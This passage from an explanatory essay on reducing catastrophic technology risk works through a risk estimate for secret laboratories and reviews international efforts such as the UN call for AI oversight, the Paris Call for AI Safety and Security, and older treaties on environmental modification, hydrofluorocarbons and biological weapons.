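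The methods can be combined to reduce the risk further. In the earlier example, 200 capable actors produced an 18% risk over a century. Suppose limits reduced the number of capable actors to 20, bans and payments halved the chance that each would defect, and better inspections halved the share of attempts that got through. The risk would fall to about 0.5%. None of these improvements requires perfect control, but nobody knows whether governments could achieve them. The risk would fall less if the same secret laboratory could evade all three.

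### What governments have agreed so far

Governments have hardly begun to build any of this for AI. On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, but his call doesn't bind them.

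Two weeks earlier, six countries, including France and Canada, had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents. But The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* reports that the call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign. The Montreal Protocol also started with a minority of countries, but its early members included the largest producers of ozone-depleting chemicals, and it had trade measures from the beginning.

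Older treaties cover some of the dangerous acts themselves. A 1977 convention, whose members include the United States, China and Russia, forbids hostile changes to the environment that are widespread, long-lasting or severe. It doesn't cover damage caused by a factory owner's carelessness. In 2016, the Montreal Protocol's members agreed to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases used in cooling. Climate agreements cover the longest-lived greenhouse gases, such as carbon tetrafluoride, but don't forbid making or storing them. The treaty against biological weapons would forbid a mirror bacterium made as a weapon, but it allows work on microbes for peaceful purposes, so a laboratory that made one out of curiosity might not violate it.
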